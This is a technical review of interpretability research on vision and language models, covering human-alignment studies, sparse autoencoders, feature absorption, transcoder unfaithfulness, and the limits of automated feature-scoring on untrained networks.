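Readers judge units by what looks alike to them, so a network that groups images the way people do might be easier to read. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026), Colin, Oliver and Serre tested this on six vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They studied the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on each network's last layer, rather than the network's neurons. Participants saw examples of a feature, with heatmaps of the relevant regions, and then clicked where they thought it appeared in a new image. A click on a spot of average heat scores 50%.

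They measured alignment with people on two tasks that involve picking the odd one out of three images. The fine-grained task uses images that differ in small visual details, and the coarse-grained task uses photographs of different kinds of object. Guessing is right 33% of the time on both.

| Network | Training | Readability | Coarse alignment | Fine alignment | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
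| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0% | 50.6% | 83.9% | 78.9% |
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3% | 47.5% | 85.2% | 78.2% |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 80.0% | 43.3% | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7% | 50.7% | 83.5% | 78.2% |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4% | 40.8% | 85.1% | 80.0% |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0% | 41.9% | 86.8% | 84.0% |

Readability correlated with coarse alignment at 0.84 (p = 0.04). Its correlations with fine alignment and accuracy were negative and not significant. Colin and colleagues infer that neurons are easier to read when a network sorts images into roughly the categories people use, and that closer agreement about small visual details helps little.

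The evidence for this is weak. It comes from only six networks, and a p-value of 0.04 would not be significant after correcting for the three predictors tried. The networks also differ in many ways besides alignment. Colin and colleagues report that the two networks trained on labelled images are consistently more readable than the others, but the smaller one is barely more readable than DINOv3 and CLIP.

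*Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* describes a more controlled comparison, between DINOv2 and a version of it that researchers had aligned with human similarity judgements. The aligned version was significantly more readable than both the original and DINOv3. Its features also tended to cover smaller areas of the image and to be less visually rich. So alignment changed what the network represents as well as how easily people could read it, possibly by removing some of the detail that had made the features hard to read. The comparison didn't include a model given the same amount of extra training without the human judgements, so it lacks the control for retraining that a study of pruning would need.

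Colin and colleagues came closer to studying the network's computation by testing the features that contributed most to the predictions of a simple classifier trained on the last layer. Their score still measures only whether people could find those features.

### Models with few parts

The studies so far leave open whether sparsity helps readers. The clearest experiments use models much simpler than neural networks. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. The formula used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The researchers chose formulas and apartments so that the predictions were the same in every condition (with one deliberate exception), so differences in behaviour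 came from the presentation. They recruited 3,800 people across four experiments.

People who saw the two-feature formula with its coefficients were best at predicting the model's output. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, found a similar pattern with 1,000 participants. The more arithmetic operations a model required, the less accurately people could run it themselves or say how its prediction would change with the input. For models small enough to work through by hand, sparsity therefore meets the condition Doshi-Velez and Kim set for using it as a proxy.

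Being able to simulate the model didn't help people use it well. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the short formula followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared.

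These experiments are designed to test only readers. They are useful here because they separate predicting what a model will do from catching its errors, when "interpretable" can refer to either. A sparse model can make the first easier without making the second easier.

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, studied sparsity in concept bottleneck models, which are image networks that score a list of named concepts and then classify the image from those scores alone. The main task was to identify bird species from 312 attributes, such as bill and wing colour. They measured sparsity as the share of concepts inactive on an image, and precision as the share of active concepts that human annotators had also marked for that image.

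Two of their networks show that a sparse network's active concepts can be mostly wrong. Both networks left about 96% of concepts inactive and identified roughly 77% of the birds correctly. In the one trained on human-labelled attributes, 54% of the active concepts were right, compared with only 18% in the one that took its concept scores from a general model of images and text. The final layer of each network uses exactly the listed concepts, so the short list is a faithful record of which numbers went into the answer. But most of the names attached to those numbers in the second network are wrong, so a reader who relied on them would misunderstand what the network had detected.

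Panousis and Marcos showed 50 participants the lists of active concepts for 30 images each and asked whether the network had probably classified each image correctly. They call the average answer trust. Across networks, trust correlated with sparsity at 0.63 (p = 0.09), with precision at 0.94, and with Clarity, their own score, at 0.97. Clarity is the harmonic mean of sparsity, precision and accuracy. Once they controlled for Clarity, sparsity did not help predict trust. This is unsurprising because Clarity already includes sparsity, but the correlation was still 0.97 when they left sparsity out of the formula, so precision seems to account for most of Clarity's correlation with trust.

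The p-values imply that these correlations are based on only eight networks, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Trust is also a weaker outcome than those in the apartment experiments, because it measures whether people expected the network to be right, not whether they could tell when it was. The correlation between trust and the networks' accuracy was −0.47. With so few networks, that could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that people trusted the more accurate networks more.

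## Sparse autoencoders and the shortest description of an activation

In the bird classifiers, people chose the list of concepts before training began. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list from a layer's activations. Training also rewards sparsity, so L0 is both part of the training objective and a measure of the result. Researchers hope that the shortest accurate description of an activation will consist of the features the network itself uses.

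### From activation to code and back

An SAE takes a layer's activation on one token, a vector x of n numbers, and turns it into m latent activations, where m is usually much larger than n. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two steps as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder, on the left, measures how far x points in a direction specific to each latent, adds an offset, and applies an activation rule σ that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder, on the right, gives each latent an output direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant vector. Training minimises

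‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

averaged over many tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error, S penalises codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the balance between them.

Ideally S would be L0, but a small change to the weights usually doesn't change the number of active latents, so L0 gives no useful gradient for training. Early SAEs instead used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations. L1 shrinks large activations as well as removing small ones, which makes the reconstruction worse. Training could also lower the penalty without changing x̂ by halving a latent's activation and doubling the length of its output direction, so researchers fix the length of every output direction at 1.

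*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposed the TopK rule because reconstruction and sparsity are hard to balance. TopK keeps the k largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. BatchTopK lets the number of nonzero latents vary between tokens as long as it averages k, and JumpReLU learns a separate cut-off for each latent.

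Researchers usually report L0 together with the reconstruction error and a third number, loss recovered:

(L_ablated − L_SAE) ÷ (L_ablated − L_model).

L_model is the language model's normal prediction error, L_SAE is its error when x̂ replaces x, and L_ablated is its error when zeros or an average activation replaces x. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents and an L0 of about 35 to 44. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 and loss recovered rose from 91.5% to 98.0%.

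*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that loss recovered makes SAEs look better than they are. A commenter there gives an example in which the model's error is 2 normally, 3 with the SAE inserted, and 13 with the layer's state replaced by zeros. Loss recovered is then 10 ÷ 11, or 91%, although an increase from 2 to 3 is a severe loss of ability. The percentage is high because deleting a whole layer's state does so much damage. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually left a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

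Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that the features are real, since the layer's own coordinates reconstruct its activations perfectly. *StefanHex's Shortform* tested k-means clustering, which replaces each activation with the centre of its nearest cluster. This explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones.

### When the sparsest code is the right one

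The best argument that sparsity finds real structure is a uniqueness result. Suppose every activation x is a weighted sum of at most k features, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and z has at most k non-zero entries. If another code z′ also has at most k non-zero entries and gives the same x, then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If every set of 2k columns of D is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a linear combination of the others, then z = z′. So x has only one code this sparse, even if infinitely many less sparse codes also fit.

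For example, take three feature directions in a plane: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals both 3a + 4b and 5c. If only one feature is active at a time, 5c is correct, and looking for the shortest code finds it. If a and b were both active, the shortest code would still be 5c, but it would be wrong. The theorem doesn't cover that case because for k = 2 it requires four independent directions, and a plane has only two.

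Real layers have many more dimensions. GPT-2's residual stream has 768, and the SAEs above use about 40 latents at a time. Any 80 randomly chosen directions in 768 dimensions are independent, so overcrowding need not be a problem.

An SAE also has to learn D, which is harder. Hillar and Sommer proved a uniqueness theorem for this task in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. If the data cover enough combinations of active features, any other dictionary that describes the data exactly and just as sparsely has the same directions, apart from their order and scale.

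Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues confirmed in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that an SAE can recover the right features under favourable conditions. They built artificial activations from four perpendicular directions. One direction was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, all independently of one another. An SAE with four latents recovered every direction perfectly.

Even if a unique answer exists, training may not find it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features under four conditions: they share an objective, they have enough data, training comes close to the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. The theorem assumes the last two conditions, and both are doubtful for real models.

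Sparse autoencoders also rely on the assumption that an activation is a sum of the features the network uses. Bushnaq describes a hypothetical model that represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants, and others read the "furriness" direction to predict who will have an allergic reaction. The animal features add up to the whole activation, and so do the attribute features, so a dictionary that gave both sets their true values would produce an activation twice as large as the real one. A dictionary of only animals makes the allergy circuit look like a thousand small connections, and a dictionary of only attributes splits up the elephant circuit in a similar way.

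One commenter objected that the attributes are the real units and an elephant is just a common bundle of them. Bushnaq replied that some circuits still depend on the elephant direction itself, and would be very hard to recognise in a graph built from attributes. Nobody has shown how common this is in real models. If it is common, a network could have a definite set of features that no single sparse code fully lists.

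### Feature absorption

Even when activations are sums of features, the sparsest code can be wrong if one feature implies another. For example, every token for "snake" starts with S. Let s and n be perpendicular unit vectors representing "starts with S" and "snake". The activation is s on "sun" and s + n on "snake".

In a faithful dictionary, one latent reads and writes s, the other reads and writes n, and both are active on "snake". Now suppose that the first latent reads s − n and still writes s, while the second reads n and writes s + n:

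| Input | First latent | Second latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | (s − n)·s = 1 | n·s = 0 | s |
| "snake" | (s − n)·(s + n) = 0 | n·(s + n) = 1 | s + n |

The reconstruction is still exact, but only one latent is active on "snake". Both L0 and the L1 penalty fall from 2 to 1. (If output directions must have length 1, the L1 penalty falls to 1.41.) The second dictionary therefore scores better on the objective, even though its "starts with S" latent is inactive on "snake". Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption".

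They also prove that partial absorption lowers the expected L1 penalty, which is p(2 − δ) + q. Here p is the share of inputs with both features, q is the share with only the general one, and δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. With p = 5% and q = 20%, the penalty falls from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. The uniqueness theorem doesn't prevent this because "snake" never occurs without "starts with S", so the data lack the combination needed to distinguish the two dictionaries.

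Chanin and colleagues changed their artificial data so that one feature was active only when another was, and the SAE learned this kind of dictionary. Letting the more specific feature occur alone 5% of the time weakened absorption but did not remove it.

The researchers found a real example in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. One latent in an SAE with 16,000 latents seemed to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on the token "short". A latent specific to "short" was active there, and its output direction contained a small "starts with S" component. Ablating this latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent before ablating it, the effect disappeared. So the model used the first-letter information on that token even though the latent that seemed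 to represent it was inactive.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts it, because it requires the general latent to be completely inactive and one other latent to have a much larger effect than the rest. Lowering the sparsity doesn't fully solve the problem. At low L0, the first-letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words. At high L0, they missed fewer words but were more often active on the wrong ones.

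A dictionary with feature absorption still represents the activations accurately. The error occurs when a person labels a latent from its clearest examples and then assumes the property is absent whenever the latent does not activate. This would be a serious mistake with a latent meant to detect deception, for example.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

If an SAE recovered the network's own features, a larger dictionary should either find the same ones or add some that were missing. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. They compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents and found 657 latents in the larger one with no close counterpart in the smaller, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information.

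Other latents in the larger SAEs duplicated information that the smaller SAEs already captured, and some resembled several of the smaller SAEs' latents at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. If there are three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six latents can describe a blue square with "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one latent for each combination and describe the same image with "blue square" alone, which lowers L0 from 2 to 1 without adding information.

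*Interpretability as Compression* proposes judging SAEs by description length, the number of bits needed to send the latent activations, instead of L0. It notes that optimising only reconstruction and sparsity favours extremely wide and sparse SAEs. In the shapes example, if all nine images are equally likely, naming a colour and a shape takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 bits and naming one of nine combinations takes log₂ 9 bits, both equal to 3.17. The dictionary of nine therefore has a lower L0 but not a shorter description. The proposal leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself because, over a large dataset, they add little per activation. If they were included, the dictionary of six would give the shorter total description.

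To test whether this happens in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the output directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model shown the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. This suggests that many latents are compounds, but it doesn't identify the true parts. The second SAE also optimises for sparsity, and it explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

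### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs of the same size, about 32,000 latents each, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents one to one to maximize total similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

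Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. Its alignment with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but a good description does not guarantee that another run would find the same latent.

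How much SAEs disagree depends on how they are trained. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Agreement rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries.

Ghosh and colleagues found something similar when they varied the amount of training data. They compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE, the share of latents that closely matched the reference was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. But reconstruction was close to the reference after 5 million tokens, and the auto-interpretability score did not rise consistently with more data. A researcher could not have learned from either score that most of the individual latents were still changing.

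Low agreement may exaggerate how much the dictionaries differ. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others which found that seed-dependent latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they lie in small subspaces that recur from run to run. The latents of two SAEs might span the same plane but lie along different axes within it, so that none of them match. If this is the main reason for the low agreement, the subspaces are properties of the network and the individual latents in them are partly products of training the SAE.

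### Replacing a computation

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) studies transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation, whereas an SAE describes the layer's state. A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and predicts its output through a wider, sparsely active layer. Anthropic uses transcoders to build a replacement model in which researchers can trace direct interactions between features.

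This allows a new kind of error, because two different algorithms can give the same output. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each number in its input separately. Trained on random inputs, a transcoder found the correct algorithm, with one feature for the positive part of each number and one for the negative part. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, appear 5% of the time. The transcoder learned a feature that detected this entire input and produced the full output.

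The correct algorithm needs three active features on that input and the memorised answer needs one, so the sparsity objective favours memorisation. The network itself processes this input like any other. Memorisation appeared only with both repetition and pressure towards sparsity. Olah describes the experiments as very preliminary.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows a related failure across layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. This helps when several layers build up the same feature, because the feature then appears once in a circuit instead of once per layer.

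The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with each input either +1 or −1. A longer account on the forum LessWrong gives the details. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

In the first layer, one of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer then computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

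A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The transcoder's circuit therefore computed the answer directly from the inputs, as it did the intermediate values. A transcoder trained with a separate set of features for each layer did learn to compute the answer from the intermediate values e, f, g and h.

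Sparsity favors the shortcut because a feature that is already active can write to another layer with little added penalty. TopK limits only the number of active features, so the extra writing doesn't count against the limit. With the usual penalty on the combined size of a feature's output weights, writing equally to N layers incurs about √N times the penalty of writing to one, whereas using a separate feature for each layer would incur about N times the penalty.

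A commenter on the post asked whether this matters, since a single layer could have computed the whole function. The researchers answered that the circuit is meant to show how the original network solved the task. Cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the original network, but the transcoder's circuit has no such connection, so it wrongly predicts that the cut will change nothing.

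The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the model's top prediction came from features in the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, but with separate transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers.

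The two methods also explained a memorised passage differently. The MIT software licence contains a list of verbs that ends in "sell". The separate transcoders had general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering them (changing their strength) made the model predict "selling" instead. In an invented licence, the same steering shifted predictions from present-tense verbs towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing". The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose circuit looked like pure memorisation. They say they can't be certain which account is right without a known correct circuit. They suggest penalising each layer's output weights separately, but a commenter who had tried this on another model saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

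### Training and certifying for faithfulness

Researchers can train for faithfulness as well as sparsity, so these failures don't show that the two always conflict. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's. The Jacobian records how each output responds to a small change in each input. The memorised feature responds to a combination of inputs that the network treats separately, which makes the two Jacobians differ, and the penalty removed the feature almost completely.

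*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests whether SAEs and transcoders stay accurate when someone rewords a sentence. It compares the 20 most active features before and after rewording, and measures their overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. For a GPT-2 SAE, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap to 0.37 on average, and having a language model rephrase the sentence reduced it to 0.13.

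They then used formal verification to prove an upper limit on the SAE's reconstruction error over a region of activations around a sentence, including mixtures that no real sentence produces. Fine-tuning a GPT-2 SAE to reduce this limit lowered it by about 90% and lowered the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9. The SAE became both sparser and more accurate over the region, so it could have been sparser to begin with without losing accuracy there. But the baseline received no extra training, so ordinary fine-tuning might account for some of the improvement.

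The proof also covers only reconstruction. The absorbed "snake" dictionary would pass it, because it exactly reconstructs every mixture of the activations on "sun" and "snake". Retraining the SAE did not make its readings much more stable either. Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive rewording. They attribute this to the language model, which changed its prediction for 21% of the single-word replacements, and if they are right, a faithful dictionary's readings should change too.

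Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, certify predictions instead of activations. They run the language model on the SAE's reconstruction, restricted to a pool of latents chosen on separate data, and prove that with high probability

model's true error ≤ measured error with the SAE + reconstruction gap + allowance for missing latents + sampling margin.

The reconstruction gap is the average change in error caused by using x̂, and the allowance covers new inputs that need latents outside the pool. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if the limit is below the error of guessing uniformly among all tokens. They obtained informative certificates for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B.

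Uniform guessing is a very low standard for a language model, much like the zeroed activations used as the baseline for loss recovered. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also say explicitly that the certificate is not meant to show that individual latents have the right meaning or causal role.

### From when a latent is active to what it does

Researchers often choose latents by how their activations vary with some behaviour, then steer or ablate those latents to change the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that how a latent's activations vary with a behaviour does not generally determine how steering or ablating the latent will affect that behaviour.

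For example, suppose a layer has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is 0 on every natural prompt. The outputs F = x₁ and G = x₁ + 5x₂ are then identical on all the data, so any score computed from the data is the same for both. Yet adding 1 to x₂ leaves F unchanged and raises G by 5. The theorem applies to correlations, differences between averages and any other statistic of the observed activations and outputs. It would also apply to auto-interpretability scores, which use activations and text but no interventions.

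Guo and colleagues propose measuring

α = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H),

where H is the activation, Δ(H) is the change that the intervention makes to it, and ∇F(H) is the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to small changes in each coordinate. This estimates the intervention's effect on the assumption that the output changes in a straight line, so it is most reliable for small changes.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that a standard discovery method ranked first hardly changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that ablation changed the activation much less. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their overall results, but those results show the same pattern. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, when an ablation had an effect,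 the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases. A linear fit to the observed activations was correct in 17–35%. This is worse than chance, probably in part because the fit used only the last token and so predicted no effect for latents active only on earlier tokens.

Anyone with access to a model's weights can compute the gradient with only one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues found that ablating latents chosen by gradient had larger average effects on new prompts than ablating latents chosen by correlation, rank tests or the linear fit.

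## Scoring features from untrained networks

A sparse autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model describe and score them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to language models with random weights. The average scores were often close to those of trained models, so a high average does not show that the latents reflect anything the network learned.

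### How a language model scores a latent

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in three steps. The researcher first runs the network on a large body of text and records where each latent is active. A language model then reads passages that activate the latent (40 passages of 32 tokens each in this paper), with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description. Finally, a language model uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages.

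The last step has several versions. In simulation, the model predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, it reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, it reads passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens that activate the latent.

Here are three fuzzing items, shortened from the prompt that Paulo and colleagues used. The description is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", and the marked tokens are in bold.

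| Passage | Are the marks right? |
|---|---|
| Patriots **tight end** Rob Gronkowski | Yes |
| LSU **defensive** end Isaiah Washington (94) speaks **to the** | No |
| they are large, demanding **men** | No |

Every marked token has to fit the description, so "to the" is enough to make the second item wrong.

Researchers often summarise the answers as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen correct item than to a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUROC of 1 means that every correct item ranks above every incorrect one. For example, if the model's confidence is 0.9 and 0.4 on two correct items and 0.6 and 0.2 on two incorrect ones, the correct item ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

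Fuzzing can give a high score to a description that identifies the right tokens but not the right contexts. One latent in Gemma 2 9B was active on "is" in phrases such as "this is technically correct syntax". Its description, roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. A marked "is" fits the description, but so many passages contain linking verbs that the description hardly helps identify which ones activate the latent.

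When Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well descriptions matched passages, the ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Fuzzing is therefore a fair substitute for a human reader, at least on average.

Scores for individual latents are much less reliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text, the random draw of passages, the model that writes the descriptions and their wording. These choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. For Pythia 160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, but the ten highest-scoring latents on one draw of passages overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing was also sensitive to wording. When the researchers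 paraphrased the descriptions, stable differences between latents accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in fuzzing scores, compared with more than 80% for simulation and detection.

None of these scores measures how a latent affects the output, so Paulo and colleagues propose intervention scoring. They change the latent while the network generates text, then measure how much this raises the probability that a language model assigns to the latent's description, compared with text generated without the change. One latent made the network produce words about reputation, although no simple description covered the contexts where it was active. Intervention scores were higher for a trained SAE than for a randomly initialised one, and higher for real descriptions than for randomly assigned ones. They correlated slightly negatively with fuzzing scores, so the latents that are easiest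 to describe by their inputs are not generally the easiest to describe by their effects.

### Five versions of each model

Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model, with different weights or embeddings (the starting vectors that a model assigns to tokens).

| Version | Difference from the ordinary model |
|---|---|
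| Trained | None |
| Step 0 | Has the weights from before training began |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Has random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | As above, but keeps the trained input and output embeddings |
| Control | Has trained weights, but each token gets a fresh random vector every time it appears |

In the control, the word "papers" never has the same starting vector twice, so no latent can respond to it consistently.

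They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and score descriptions of them.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Detection scores were similar. The gap between trained and random versions was larger in small models such as Pythia 70M, where the random versions scored relatively low. The usual reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for both versions, except for loss recovered, which differed because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

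The pattern held when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much data, and when they varied the dictionary size and the number of active latents. They also tried a very small SAE on Pythia 1B, with four active latents per token. It reconstructed the activations much worse than the larger SAEs did, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar. The score is therefore a poor guide both to how much of a layer an SAE captures and to whether the network has learned anything.

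The re-randomised models resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 model did, possibly because they kept the overall size of the trained weights. Using the step-0 model as the only null would therefore have made training look more important than it was.

### Latents tied to single tokens

Heap and colleagues expected the latents of trained and random networks to differ in kind, even where their scores were alike. To test this, they measured how a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. Let pₜ be the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, in the passages used to write its description. The token entropy is

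H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A latent active only on the token "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits.

Unlike the average scores, entropy distinguished the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, it rose from the early layers to the later ones, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it was generally lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers.

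Examples from Pythia 6.9B illustrate the difference. In the step-0 model, one latent was active on "papers" whether the text was about abrasive papers, essays or a vehicle's documents. In a re-randomised model, a latent in layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as responding to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something, a poor description of a very simple latent. A latent in layer 8 of the trained model responded most strongly to "Development" in names such as "Economic Development Corporation".

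That last latent would have low entropy even if it responded only in economic contexts, because entropy depends on which tokens activate a latent and ignores the text around them. High entropy does not show that a latent is abstract, since the control's latents had consistently high entropy and were nearly impossible to describe. Heap and colleagues say that entropy does not measure abstractness directly.

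Entropy is more informative when combined with the fuzzing score. In the random versions of Pythia 6.9B, high-entropy latents, which are spread over many tokens, tended to have worse descriptions. The trained model had some latents with both high entropy and high scores, so their descriptions captured something that many different tokens have in common. These latents are the study's best evidence of structure that came from training.

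Trained networks also have single-token latents. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* analysed 3.5 million features from five models and found that these latents are concentrated in layer 0. They seem to become less common in the later layers of a trained network, but not in those of a random one.

### Why random networks score well

One explanation is that the score mostly describes the text. Language consists of recurring tokens, most of them rare, and a network can keep them apart without any training. Heap and colleagues show why with a simple model. Suppose a layer's input is again x = Dz, with feature directions D and a sparse code z. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

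Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed but z has not, so there is still a sparse code for an SAE to find. In a toy example, this structure also remained after the data passed through a small random ReLU network.

The control supports this explanation, because scores fell to about chance when tokens no longer had consistent vectors. The models with random embeddings also scored well, so the vectors do not need to contain anything learned, and it seems to be enough for each token to have the same vector every time.

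Another possibility is that the SAE accurately describes a simple computation. A random network preserves the sparse structure of its input and may add more. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors and random noise through an untrained two-layer network. In both cases, SAEs achieved a better balance of sparsity and reconstruction on the outputs than on the inputs. The researchers leave open whether preserving or adding structure matters more in random transformers. Either way, the latents could accurately describe the random network, but it would be a mistake to infer that training produced them.

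Averages also hide the learned features, which is compatible with both explanations. If single-token latents are easy to describe, a network full of them can get the same average score as a network with a mix of simple and abstract latents. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones, and the entropy results suggest that they do find more.

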